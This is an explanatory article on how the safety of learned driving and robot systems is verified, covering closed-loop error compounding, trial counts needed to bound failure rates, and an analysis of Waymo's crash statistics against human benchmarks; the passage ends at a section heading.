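# Verifying the safety of learned agents that act on learned perception

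## Why is an agent that learned both to see and to act hard to verify?

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that observes its surroundings, then chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots and AI programs that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Engineers used to write the rules for such agents by hand. Now neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers set by training on examples, do much of the interpretation of camera images and increasingly choose the actions too. Verifying an agent means showing that it meets a stated safety requirement, such as that a car stays in its lane. This is hard when the agent learned both to see and to act from data, and the size of its networks is only one of the reasons.

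*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic loop with an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A camera takes a picture. Perception, the part of the system that turns sensor data into an estimate of the situation, estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline. The policy, also called the controller, uses that estimate to choose a steering command. The aircraft moves, and the camera takes its next picture from the new position. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes what the system perceives next. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the same loop in robots. A robot arm that reaches for a cup may block its own camera's view of the cup, while a small push may reveal how the object responds to force.

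### How developers build the loop

*Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes modular pipelines, end-to-end systems and vision-language-action models (VLAs) for driving. A modular pipeline uses separate components, some learned and some hand-written, to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path. Each component passes a readable result to the next. The known weakness of this design is that an error in one component carries over to later ones. An end-to-end system maps sensor data to actions using one trained network or several trained together. A VLA is a network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot or vehicle actions.

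All of these are in use in 2026, though the boundaries between them have blurred. Adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance still resemble the modular loop of the taxiing aircraft. Tesla scrapped its modular code for an end-to-end architecture, and the British company Wayve trains a single model for the entire driving task, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The Chinese carmaker XPENG sells a system under the VLA name, but XPENG (2026) describes the second generation as going straight from visual input to driving commands, with no language step. Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) reported the full rollout in September. MotorBox's *Ho provato Xpeng P7 con VLA 2.0 in Cina* notes that the system counts as Level 2 assistance on production cars, which means a human driver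 has to supervise it. Several other manufacturers plan to deploy supervised products of this type from 2026 onwards, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, takes an approach in between. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the industry replaced its many small modules, which had become impossible to maintain, with fewer, larger models. Waymo trains these models jointly, from sensors to trajectory, but also has them output explicit objects and road layout. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that this lets a separate onboard layer use those outputs to check each trajectory the main model proposes.

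Whether a system is built from modules or as a single end-to-end system determines what an inspector can look at. A modular system can produce a list of detected objects, which an inspector can compare with the street. A steering angle is much harder to judge on its own. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, who has the opposite interest, has said that Tesla once preferred modules because they were "so much easier to debug". He gave them up because writing human values into code proved too difficult. That is a real objection to modules, because a readable intermediate result helps only if it contains what the decision depends on.

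### A car, a camera and an obstacle

A simple example is a simulated car approaching a stationary obstacle, studied in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026). A perception network estimates the distance to the obstacle from each 32-by-32-pixel image taken by a front camera. A learned controller uses that estimate and the car's true speed to choose a braking command 20 times a second. In the paper's model, the car decelerates at 2.53 m/s² without braking and at 7.93 m/s² under full braking.

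We assume the car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). Under full braking, its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 225 / (2 × 7.93) = 14.2 metres. It travels 0.75 metres between images. To simplify the arithmetic, we also assume that it holds its speed whenever the brakes are off. The safety requirement is that the distance to the obstacle must never reach zero.

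Nobody can write down the corresponding requirement on the images. A programmer who checks a sorting routine has a complete specification, since the output must contain the same items in order. There is no comparable rule for which arrangements of pixels show an obstacle 14 metres away, a pedestrian or a lane. Mitra and colleagues give the example of lane markings, which it would be unrealistic to define by the colour density of pixels. One can instead require that the estimated distance lie within some margin of the true distance. That requirement is useful, but a tool that analyses only the network cannot check it, because the true distance is a fact about the world that is not in the network's input. Someone has to supply it, which is straightforward in simulation and more expensive in instrumented road tests. A car in ordinary use does not have the true distance.

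Testers cannot try every possible image. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, a greyscale picture of just 32 by 32 pixels can take about 10^2466 different forms, and the XPENG that MotorBox drove takes in far more data, from eleven cameras and three radars. Nearly all of those forms are noise that no road would ever produce, but they are hard to exclude because no formula lists the images a camera can produce of a given scene under every light and weather. Testers also cannot safely infer how a neural network will respond to images between the ones they tried, because slight changes in the surroundings can change its output.

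### What there is to establish

Verification checks a system against its written requirements. Validation checks whether a system that meets those requirements is fit for actual use. For example, a car could meet a requirement to stop short of every stationary obstacle and still hit a moving cyclist. Certification is an authority's decision that the evidence satisfies a law or a standard. When nobody can write the requirement for the images, verification covers less of the system and validation has to cover more.

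Any such finding holds only within the system's operational design domain (ODD), the places, weather, speeds and situations for which the maker declares it fit. For an aircraft that lands by camera, the ODD may include a range of sun angles. The usual measure within the ODD is the failure rate, the number of defined failures per mile, hour, task or demand. The definition of failure matters because the car with fewer collisions may have more hard braking events.

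### The agent's actions select its next inputs

Ordinary statistics for testing a classifier assume that the test cases don't depend on the classifier's answers, but in a closed loop the agent's actions affect what it sees next. If the policy steers slightly too far left, the next image shows the road from that position, and the training data may contain few images like it.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed what this does to imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the central result. Let a task last T steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learned policy picks a different action from the expert's, measured on the situations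 that the expert encountered. Then

expected total cost of the policy ≤ expected total cost of the expert + T²ε.

The bound contains T² because one departure from the expert can affect every later step. At each step, the policy has on average at most a probability ε of departing from the expert for the first time. After that, it may face situations that no recording covers, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Each step therefore adds on average at most εT to the expected cost, and the T steps together add at most T²ε.

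If a policy has a 0.1% chance of error at each step and errors at different steps are independent, the chance of at least one error in a 500-step task is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%. At 20 decisions a second, that task is 25 seconds of driving. A policy that stayed among familiar situations would average half a mistake per task, but the bound allows for an extra cost of 250, as if the policy had gone wrong on half its steps.

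That is a worst case, although Ross and colleagues note that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the task's length, T. In practice, the extra cost depends largely on whether mistakes are recoverable. For example, a car that has drifted 20 centimetres can steer back, but one doing 15 m/s ten metres from an obstacle has no good action left. If the policy errs with probability ε in the situations it brings about itself, and each mistake adds at most u to the expert's cost of finishing the task from there, the extra cost is at most uTε, which for a fixed u grows only in proportion to T.

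Ross and colleagues propose a remedy that addresses the cause, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The learner drives, the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action it should have taken, and the learner trains again on the old and new data together. Over repeated rounds, the training data come to cover the situations that the learner's mistakes lead to, and under the method's assumptions the expected number of errors grows linearly with the length of the task. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a kart in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. However, it requires an expert who can say what to do in every odd situation the learner reaches, including near-crashes on a real road.

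Later theoretical results are mixed. The problem seems milder when the agent chooses from a fixed menu of actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites work by Foster and colleagues in which changing the training objective can be enough to remove the penalty for long tasks. But steering angles and brake pressures vary continuously, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some problems with continuous actions, the error grows exponentially with the number of steps, which is worse than growing with the square. This happens even if the learner does as well as possible on the expert's own situations and has demonstrations of any length to learn from. These problems are mathematical constructions, so they are little guide to how often a given car will go wrong, but they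 rule out a general promise that a small error on recorded data stays small on the road.

The underlying problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of use and those of the training or test data. Snow or a new city can cause it, but here the agent's own actions do.

The form of a test matters for the same reason. An open-loop test compares the system's outputs with recorded data, so the system's actions don't affect what comes next. It measures something close to ε in the situations the expert encountered. A closed-loop test, run in a simulator or on a road, lets each action change what comes next. It consists of rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task from a starting state to success, failure or timeout. Waymo has found open-loop simulation insufficient, and likens it to stepping into a video replay in which the surrounding traffic moves but doesn't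 react to the car.

### Why an accurate detector does not make a safe car

Accuracy is the wrong measure of whether a perception network makes an agent safe, as the braking car shows. In the emergency braking system of *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), a neural network detects the obstacle, and the car does not brake if the network misses it. Suppose the 15 m/s car has a system like this, which brakes fully in every frame where it detects an obstacle within 18 metres, and the detector misses the obstacle in 10 of every 100 frames.

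If the misses fall on every tenth frame, the car loses a little braking each time. It needs about 16.2 metres to stop instead of 14.2, and stops almost two metres before the obstacle. If the ten misses come in a row, starting 18 metres from the obstacle, the car travels 7.5 metres in half a second without braking. It can't stop in the remaining 10.5 metres and hits the obstacle at about 7.6 m/s (28 km/h). The detector is right in 90% of frames in both cases. The run of misses is arguably more realistic, because successive frames show nearly the same scene, and low sun that hides an obstacle in one frame will probably hide it in the next. The assumption of independent errors behind the 39% figure fails for the same reason.

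Errors in estimated distance behave similarly. Suppose the policy brakes fully once the estimated distance falls to 15 metres. An estimate that is 2 metres too long is harmless when the obstacle is 60 metres away, because the car would not brake yet anyway. The same error at close range delays braking until the obstacle is 13 metres away, and the car hits it at 4.3 m/s. An estimate that is 2 metres too short makes the car stop early, which is harmless unless somebody is following closely. That risk is why the controller in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019) does not simply brake as soon as it can. The perception networks that Akinwande and colleagues tested were off by 0.17 to 0.38 metres on average, well within this policy's 0.8-metre margin. But the error may have been larger in the few frames that determined when the car braked. Even a correct estimate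 can arrive too late, because latency, the time between an event in the world and the system's action on it, also uses up stopping distance.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, put the relation between perception and safety into a formula. They call a system safe if its true state stays inside an allowed region at all times, a definition that does not mention accuracy. For a simple linear system, and leaving out outside disturbances, the state after one step is

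x′ = (A + BK)x + BKe.

Here x is the current state and e is the error in the perceived state. A describes how the state develops on its own, B how a command changes it, and K how strongly the controller reacts to what it perceives. The perception error enters only through BK, so the same error has a larger effect when the controller reacts more strongly. Each later step multiplies that effect by A + BK, which either damps or amplifies it.

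The accuracy a detector needs therefore depends on the controller and the vehicle that use it. Wang and colleagues start with a given controller and find the largest perception error under which the system stays safe. They also propose bounding the error that a real perception network can make, so that the two numbers can be compared. In 2021 they could demonstrate these two steps only separately, and they bounded the error of only a small network that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even.

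## How many trials show that failures are rare?

Engineers can test the whole system and count how often it fails, without working out how accurate each component has to be or specifying what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. This works for both modular and end-to-end designs. Engineers need a rule for deciding which trials failed, and the number of trials they need depends mostly on how rare the failures should be.

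### The rule of three

Suppose the braking car of the previous section makes n test runs towards an obstacle and never hits it. Let p be the probability of a collision in a single run. If the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. A clean record can't show that p is zero, but a large p would have made such a record unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out every p that would have given the record less than a 5% chance. The largest p that remains satisfies

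(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 300 runs without a collision, the 95% upper bound on the collision probability is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. The approximation is rough for small samples. For ten runs it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

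The 95% means that testers who always compute their bound this way will set it too low in at most 5% of cases. The chance that this particular car's failure rate is below its bound could differ from 95%, because it also depends on what testers knew about the car beforehand.

### Road deaths

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applied this reasoning to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died on the roads, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars kill no more often than that, a developer would need 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires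 only about 4 million miles without one.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, and a car that only matches human drivers would almost certainly fail the test. At the human rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance is three, and the chance of none is 5%. A car twice as safe would have a 22% chance of no deaths. A car would have to be perhaps ten times safer than the standard to pass comfortably.

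Once failures occur, the tester needs a confidence interval for the expected number of failures, μ. If failures are rare and independent, their number follows the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of x failures is e^(−μ) μ^x / x!. When x failures have been observed, the upper end of the exact 95% interval is the μ at which x or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the μ at which x or more would have a 2.5% chance. Dividing both ends by the miles driven gives an interval for the failure rate per mile.

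| Failures observed | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 |

With no failures, the upper end is 3.7 instead of 3 because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for each side. Kalra and Paddock use a simpler formula based on the bell curve, x ± 1.96√x, where x is the number of events, and point to exact intervals when there are fewer than 30. For three failures, the simpler formula would give a range of −0.4 to 6.4, but the number of failures can't be negative.

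Google's early fleet shows how wide these intervals are in practice. By 2015 it had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes, or 846 per 100 million miles, with an exact interval of 422 to 1,514. Seven of those crashes were too minor to require a report to the authorities, and the other four give an interval of 84 to 788. Human drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or perhaps 382 with an estimate of unreported crashes included. Both human figures are below the first interval, which makes Google's cars look worse, but within the second.

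Comparing two rates takes far more driving than bounding one. Suppose a driverless car really is 20% safer than the average human driver. Over 275 million miles one would expect 3 deaths at the human rate H and 2.4 at the car's, and no actual count could tell these apart. The gap between the expected counts grows in proportion to the mileage n, while the random scatter in the car's count grows only with the square root of n. The gap is 0.2Hn and the scatter is √(0.8Hn). The usual one-sided 95% criterion requires the gap to be 1.645 times the scatter, which gives

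n = 0.8 × 1.645² / (0.2² × H) ≈ 5 billion miles.

Even then the developer has only about a 50% chance of success, because the actual count may well exceed its expected value. An 80% chance takes about 11 billion miles. These figures hold only if the human rate is known exactly, which Kalra and Paddock also assume. Comparing two driverless fleets that differ by the same 20% would take roughly 25 billion miles from each.

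Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating a death rate of 1.09 to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for their 100 cars. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objected that the fleet was too small, since 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. The objection is correct, and large mileages are attainable, as Waymo has shown by driving more than 200 million driverless miles. But by the time 100,000 cars are on public roads, they are already on sale. Their mileage could be used to judge afterwards whether releasing them was right, but Kalra and Paddock's argument is about proof before release.

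### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's customary limit is much stricter, at one catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that this limit is met takes 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, which is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand.

Two papers from 1993 made this a general argument about software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, testers would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate well.

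Butler and Finelli then considered whether developers could shorten testing by extrapolating from how much a program improves as they fix its bugs. In one experiment, a program's probability of failing on a given input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as developers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs. But each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the last, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Faster testing helps only with slow systems. Even if a program receives one input a minute in use and runs a thousand times faster in testing, finding the last bug would take 19 to 66 years. Butler and Finelli add that someone must also judge whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. This is a serious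 obstacle for a perception network, because no rule exists by which a program could check its answers.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what a person should believe about a system after t hours without a failure. If the person initially considers every failure rate equally plausible, the probability that the system survives another s hours is t/(t + s), which is one half when s = t. A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of getting through the next year. That is much less confidence than one would want in a system that must not fail during the working life of a whole fleet.

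Both arguments show that failure-free operation alone can't establish that software is this reliable, though it may still be. The arguments don't depend on how the software was developed, so they apply to neural networks just as they did to the flight-control programs of 1993.

### Small samples in robotics

Learned robots are nowhere near such levels. Experimenters often run too few trials on them to tell a good policy from a mediocre one.

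Suppose a robot arm picks up a cup in ten attempts out of ten. The usual interval for a success rate is Wilson's, which contains every success probability p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) taken at p itself. For an observed share p̂ in n trials, and z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

(2np̂ + z² ± z√(4np̂(1 − p̂) + z²)) / (2(n + z²)).

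When every trial succeeds, the lower end of the interval is n/(n + z²) and the upper end is 100%. For ten trials, the lower end is 10/13.84, or 72%. The more familiar formula calculates the standard error from the observed success rate, so after ten successes in ten trials its interval would have zero width, wrongly implying that the robot never fails.

To tell a policy that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 95% of the time, an experimenter needs

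n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.05² ≈ 430

rollouts of each. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. At a minute per rollout, that is over 14 hours of robot time for one task. A five-point difference may sound small, but it means that one policy fails twice as often as the other.

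Hardly any papers run enough trials to show that failures are rare. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 well-known papers on robot policies from 2023 to 2025 and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition was typical. None of the 13 reported confidence intervals or paired tests. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands. Of the 89 that tested on a real robot, 19 never said how many trials they ran. Among the 39 that gave a count for each task or condition, the most common number was ten. With so few trials, many published rankings are probably due to chance.

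The Toyota Research Institute set a higher standard with 50 real rollouts per task, policy and condition, and 200 in simulation. The policies run in random order, and the people running the trials don't know which one is active. The institute's team warned that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise", as Abuelsamen reports. Fifty rollouts are an improvement, but they still can't distinguish policies with similar success rates. A policy that succeeds in 45 of 50 has a Wilson interval of 79% to 96%. Separating 70% from 90% takes about 60 rollouts of each policy, so 50 are just about enough to detect a difference of that size.

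### Getting more from each rollout

Comparing two policies can take fewer trials if the trials are matched, so that both policies start from the same arrangement of objects. An easy or hard arrangement then affects both, and only the pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails carry information about the difference. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs can establish a twenty-point gap in success rate, provided that exactly one policy succeeds in 30% of the pairs. He had to assume the 30% because no figure has been published.

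Another way to run fewer trials is to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Running an ordinary 5% test after each rollout and stopping at the first significant result raises the overall false alarm rate well above 5%, because every extra look is another chance for a fluke. Sequential tests use stricter thresholds at each look to keep the total at 5%. Robot policies also differ in how far they get before failing, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to scores that record this. Abuelsamen describes work by Snyder and colleagues in which a gap that took 80 trials to establish from successes and failures took 18 with a graded score. But graded scores help mainly with deciding which policy is better. A policy that makes more progress on average may still drop a knife more often, so measuring the rate of such failures still requires counting them.

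Arkhangelskiy's benchmark, PhAIL, records how long each success takes. A robot arm moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, and the result is a curve F(t), the share of items placed within t seconds. An item that the robot drops out of reach is assigned an infinite time, so the curve levels off below 100%, and the gap between that level and 100% is the rate of unrecoverable failures. An attempt that runs out of time counts as unfinished, because it would have taken longer than the time allowed. To compare two policies, Arkhangelskiy measures the largest vertical distance between their curves for each object and averages the four distances.

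With 25 to 30 rollouts per object, this test reliably separated two pairs of policies that success rates at 30 or 60 seconds could not. It could not separate the two leaders, OpenPI's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6. Arkhangelskiy claims that his test needs about a thirtieth of the rollouts of a conventional one, which he says would take 600 to 1,500 matched pairs to detect a five-point difference. He seems to overstate the saving. The formula he prints gives roughly 310 to 780 pairs, and his own curves were 12 to 18 points apart at their widest, a gap much easier to detect than five points. The test is also sensitive to any difference between the curves, even if the policies differ only in speed, so a significant result doesn't show that one policy is safer.

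The benchmark is more persuasive in showing how much a policy's ranking depends on the choice of score. In the same rollouts, GR00T had the highest success rate at 30 seconds, OpenPI had the highest throughput relative to a human operator, and ACT beat the human's time most often.

### When the formulas don't apply

The calculations so far assume that trials are independent, the system doesn't change, test conditions match the conditions of use, and people agree on what counts as a failure. Real tests often violate all four assumptions.

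Trials that share a cause provide less information than the same number of independent trials. In Arkhangelskiy's data, each rollout contains about 4.4 placements, and their times are similar because they share a scene. If trials come in groups of m and any two in a group have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is the number of trials divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. He measured a correlation of about 0.7, which makes the divisor roughly 3, so 300 placements provide about as much information on average time as 100 independent ones. Similarly, a thousand miles on one sunny motorway are closer to one trial than to a thousand.

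Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that Kalra and Paddock's inference holds only if the car and the way people use it stay the same. Developers constantly update their software, so strictly speaking, the formulas apply only to the miles driven since the last change.

Differences between test and use can matter more than any sampling error. Suppose a car fails 20 times as often in snow as on dry roads, and snow makes up 1% of its test miles but 10% of its miles in service. Its failure rate in service will then be 2.4 times the rate in the test. More test miles with the same share of snow would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate. Even small differences in setup can have a large effect. In the PhAIL trials, GR00T completed 58% of its items when the external camera and the destination bin were on the same side of the workspace, and 36% when they were on opposite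 sides, where one bin partly hid the other. That 22-point difference is far larger than the gap between the leading policies.

Papers differ in what they count as a failure. Of the 113 papers Abuelsamen reviewed, 98 stated a criterion for success, and no two criteria were the same. Even within one benchmark, a single failure rate can hide differences that matter for safety. ACT dropped 5.7% of items out of reach, more than any other policy, but never triggered a safety stop. SmolVLA dropped 4.9%, but the operator had to stop it in 12% of its rollouts. Which policy is safer depends on whether the greater concern is broken goods or injured people.

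### What prior evidence can add

The 1993 arguments consider only testing, but engineers also draw on how a system was designed, how earlier versions behaved and what analysts have proved about its parts. Bayes' theorem can combine this knowledge with the test record. Engineers first express what they know as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test. They then multiply each probability by the chance that a system with that failure rate would have produced the test record.

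A cautious version needs only one number from the assessor. Let θ be the prior probability that catastrophic failures are practically absent. With the remaining probability, 1 − θ, the system has some unknown failure rate λ. After t hours without failure, Bayes' theorem multiplies the weight of that possibility by e^(−λt), so its contribution to the expected failure rate is proportional to λe^(−λt). This is largest when λ = 1/t, because a much worse system would have failed during the test and a much better one does little harm. Assuming this worst case,

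expected failure rate ≤ (1 − θ) / (θ × e × t), with e ≈ 2.718.

In a year, 115 vehicles could accumulate a million failure-free hours. From that test record alone, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 failures per million hours. If the assessor was also 90% sure before the test that the system practically never fails (θ = 90%), the expected rate is at most 4 per 100 million hours. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because an expected rate is a weaker claim than a 95% bound.) To get the expected rate down to aviation's one per billion hours, the assessor would have to start out 99.7% sure. The result then depends almost entirely on the prior, and the impossibility argument returns in another form, because it is unclear how anyone could justify that 99.7%.

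The method is more promising for road deaths because the target is less extreme. An assessor might be 90% confident that a car causes at most half as many deaths per mile as human drivers, even though nobody would believe that a learned detector never misses a pedestrian. By a similar calculation, about 8 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, are then enough to bring the expected rate down to the human one. Those miles mainly rule out cars that are many times worse than human drivers, and the belief that the car is better still comes from the assessor's initial 90% confidence.

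That figure has to come from evidence other than the trials it will be combined with, and not just from the developer's confidence in its own product. The assessor has to set it before seeing the trthe results of those trials. Proofs about components can contribute, as can simulations whose predictions have proved accurate on real roads. The most direct support would be a record of how similar systems performed after approval. If assessors had judged a number of comparable systems by the same methods, and about nine in ten of those they approved had gone on to meet the target, then 90% would be a reasonable starting figure. Airliner manufacturers have decades of such records for conventional flight software, but makers of learned drivers have only a few years of them, mostly from systems they have since replaced.

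## What do driverless-car crash records show?

Waymo is the only American operator that has published enough driverless mileage for the previous section's statistics to be informative. Its public crash data cover 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, through June 2026. Its cars drove 92.1 million miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Per million miles, they were in 0.01 crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with any reported injury, the rate was 0.67 for Waymo's cars and 3.77 for human drivers. All these figures include crashes that other road users caused.

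A rate of 0.01 is too rounded to calculate with, but the count behind it can be calculated from other figures. Waymo reports 94.8% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. That works out to 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. The other rows of this table come from the same calculation. The intervals use the exact Poisson method and treat the human rate as known.

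| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Three crashes is a small count, so the interval for the expected number is wide, from 0.6 to 8.8. The human benchmark is 58, and it would have to be more than six times too high for the correct figure to fall within that interval. For injuries of any severity, the benchmark would have to be nearly five times too high. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for Waymo's advantage, and the dispute is mostly about the benchmark.

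The count of three serious-injury crashes may still rise, because Waymo uses the police report to decide whether an injury was serious and lists a crash as "unknown" until it has that report. Two more such crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where its cars operate. They keep only the data for passenger vehicles on surface streets, leaving out freeways because Waymo has driven few miles on them.

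An operator's crash count includes every one of its own cars that crashes, whoever else is involved, so the human benchmark should be crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet that crashed as often as people do would look about 1.7 times as dangerous if it were compared with the 1.9 figure.

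The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. To correct for this, Waymo divides the reported human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%, from about 2.6 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the serious-injury and airbag benchmarks, which probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are.

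The last step adjusts for where the cars drive. Suppose people have 2 injury crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and 6 in its centre, and do half their driving in each, so the city's average is 4. A robotaxi fleet that drives 75% of its miles in the centre should be compared with a rate of 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. Waymo does this for small squares on the map. It can't do the same for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

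Waymo's overall percentage reduction in injury crashes, compared with human drivers, depends partly on where it has chosen to operate. The human benchmark is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's own rates are close, at 0.56 and 0.67. Its reduction is 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco, mainly because people crash so much more in San Francisco.

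### Objections and independent checks

Waymo chose its own benchmark, but its methods have passed peer review. It also publishes its mileage and a list of the federal crash reports it counted, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. They have to trust Waymo's mileage figures, because no national rule requires companies to report them.

The most useful outside check is Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's *Rise of the machines* (2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 to study Level 4 cars, which need no human driver under specified conditions. Removing duplicates reduced 1,692 reports to 977 incidents. They excluded another 241, mostly because a human had been driving, the car was not on a public road or the event was hardly a crash (for example, a parking-gate arm touched the car). After reading the narratives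 of the remaining 736, they judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported only 22% of them to the police.

By this count, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's figure of 82% is consistent with this because it covers injury crashes over a longer period. The method needs no correction for unreported crashes, but it relies on subjective judgement, narratives written by the operators and Waymo's mileage data. Teoh and colleagues also didn't adjust for where in each urban area the cars drove. Adjusting for this would probably have widened the gap.

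The types of crash also make the result more credible, because a careful driver can avoid hitting the car in front but has much less control over the one behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Waymo's own data show a similar pattern, with 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections where 404 were expected, but 88 front-to-rear crashes where 169 were expected.

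Critics may also suspect that the crash reports are incomplete. Under an order in force since 2021, companies must report crashes in which the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of impact, and NHTSA can investigate if it suspects missing reports. Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car touched nothing or was legally parked, because the police data leave out such vehicles too. So if a Waymo car braked oddly and two other cars collided while avoiding it, the crash would not count.

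Robotaxis are often empty between fares, which lowers their injury rate without making their driving any safer. However, airbags deploy in empty cars too, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. To account for the age of the cars, the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also compared Waymo's insurance claims with those of people driving newer cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain little of the difference. A similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers is harder, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

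Remote staff can also help Waymo's cars. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, the company said that these staff give advice, which the software may reject, and do not drive the cars. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes one exception, a tool for moving a blocked car at up to 2 mph, which Waymo said it had used only in training. The crash rates are still valid, but they apply to cars that have remote help available.

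### Deaths, freeways and new cities

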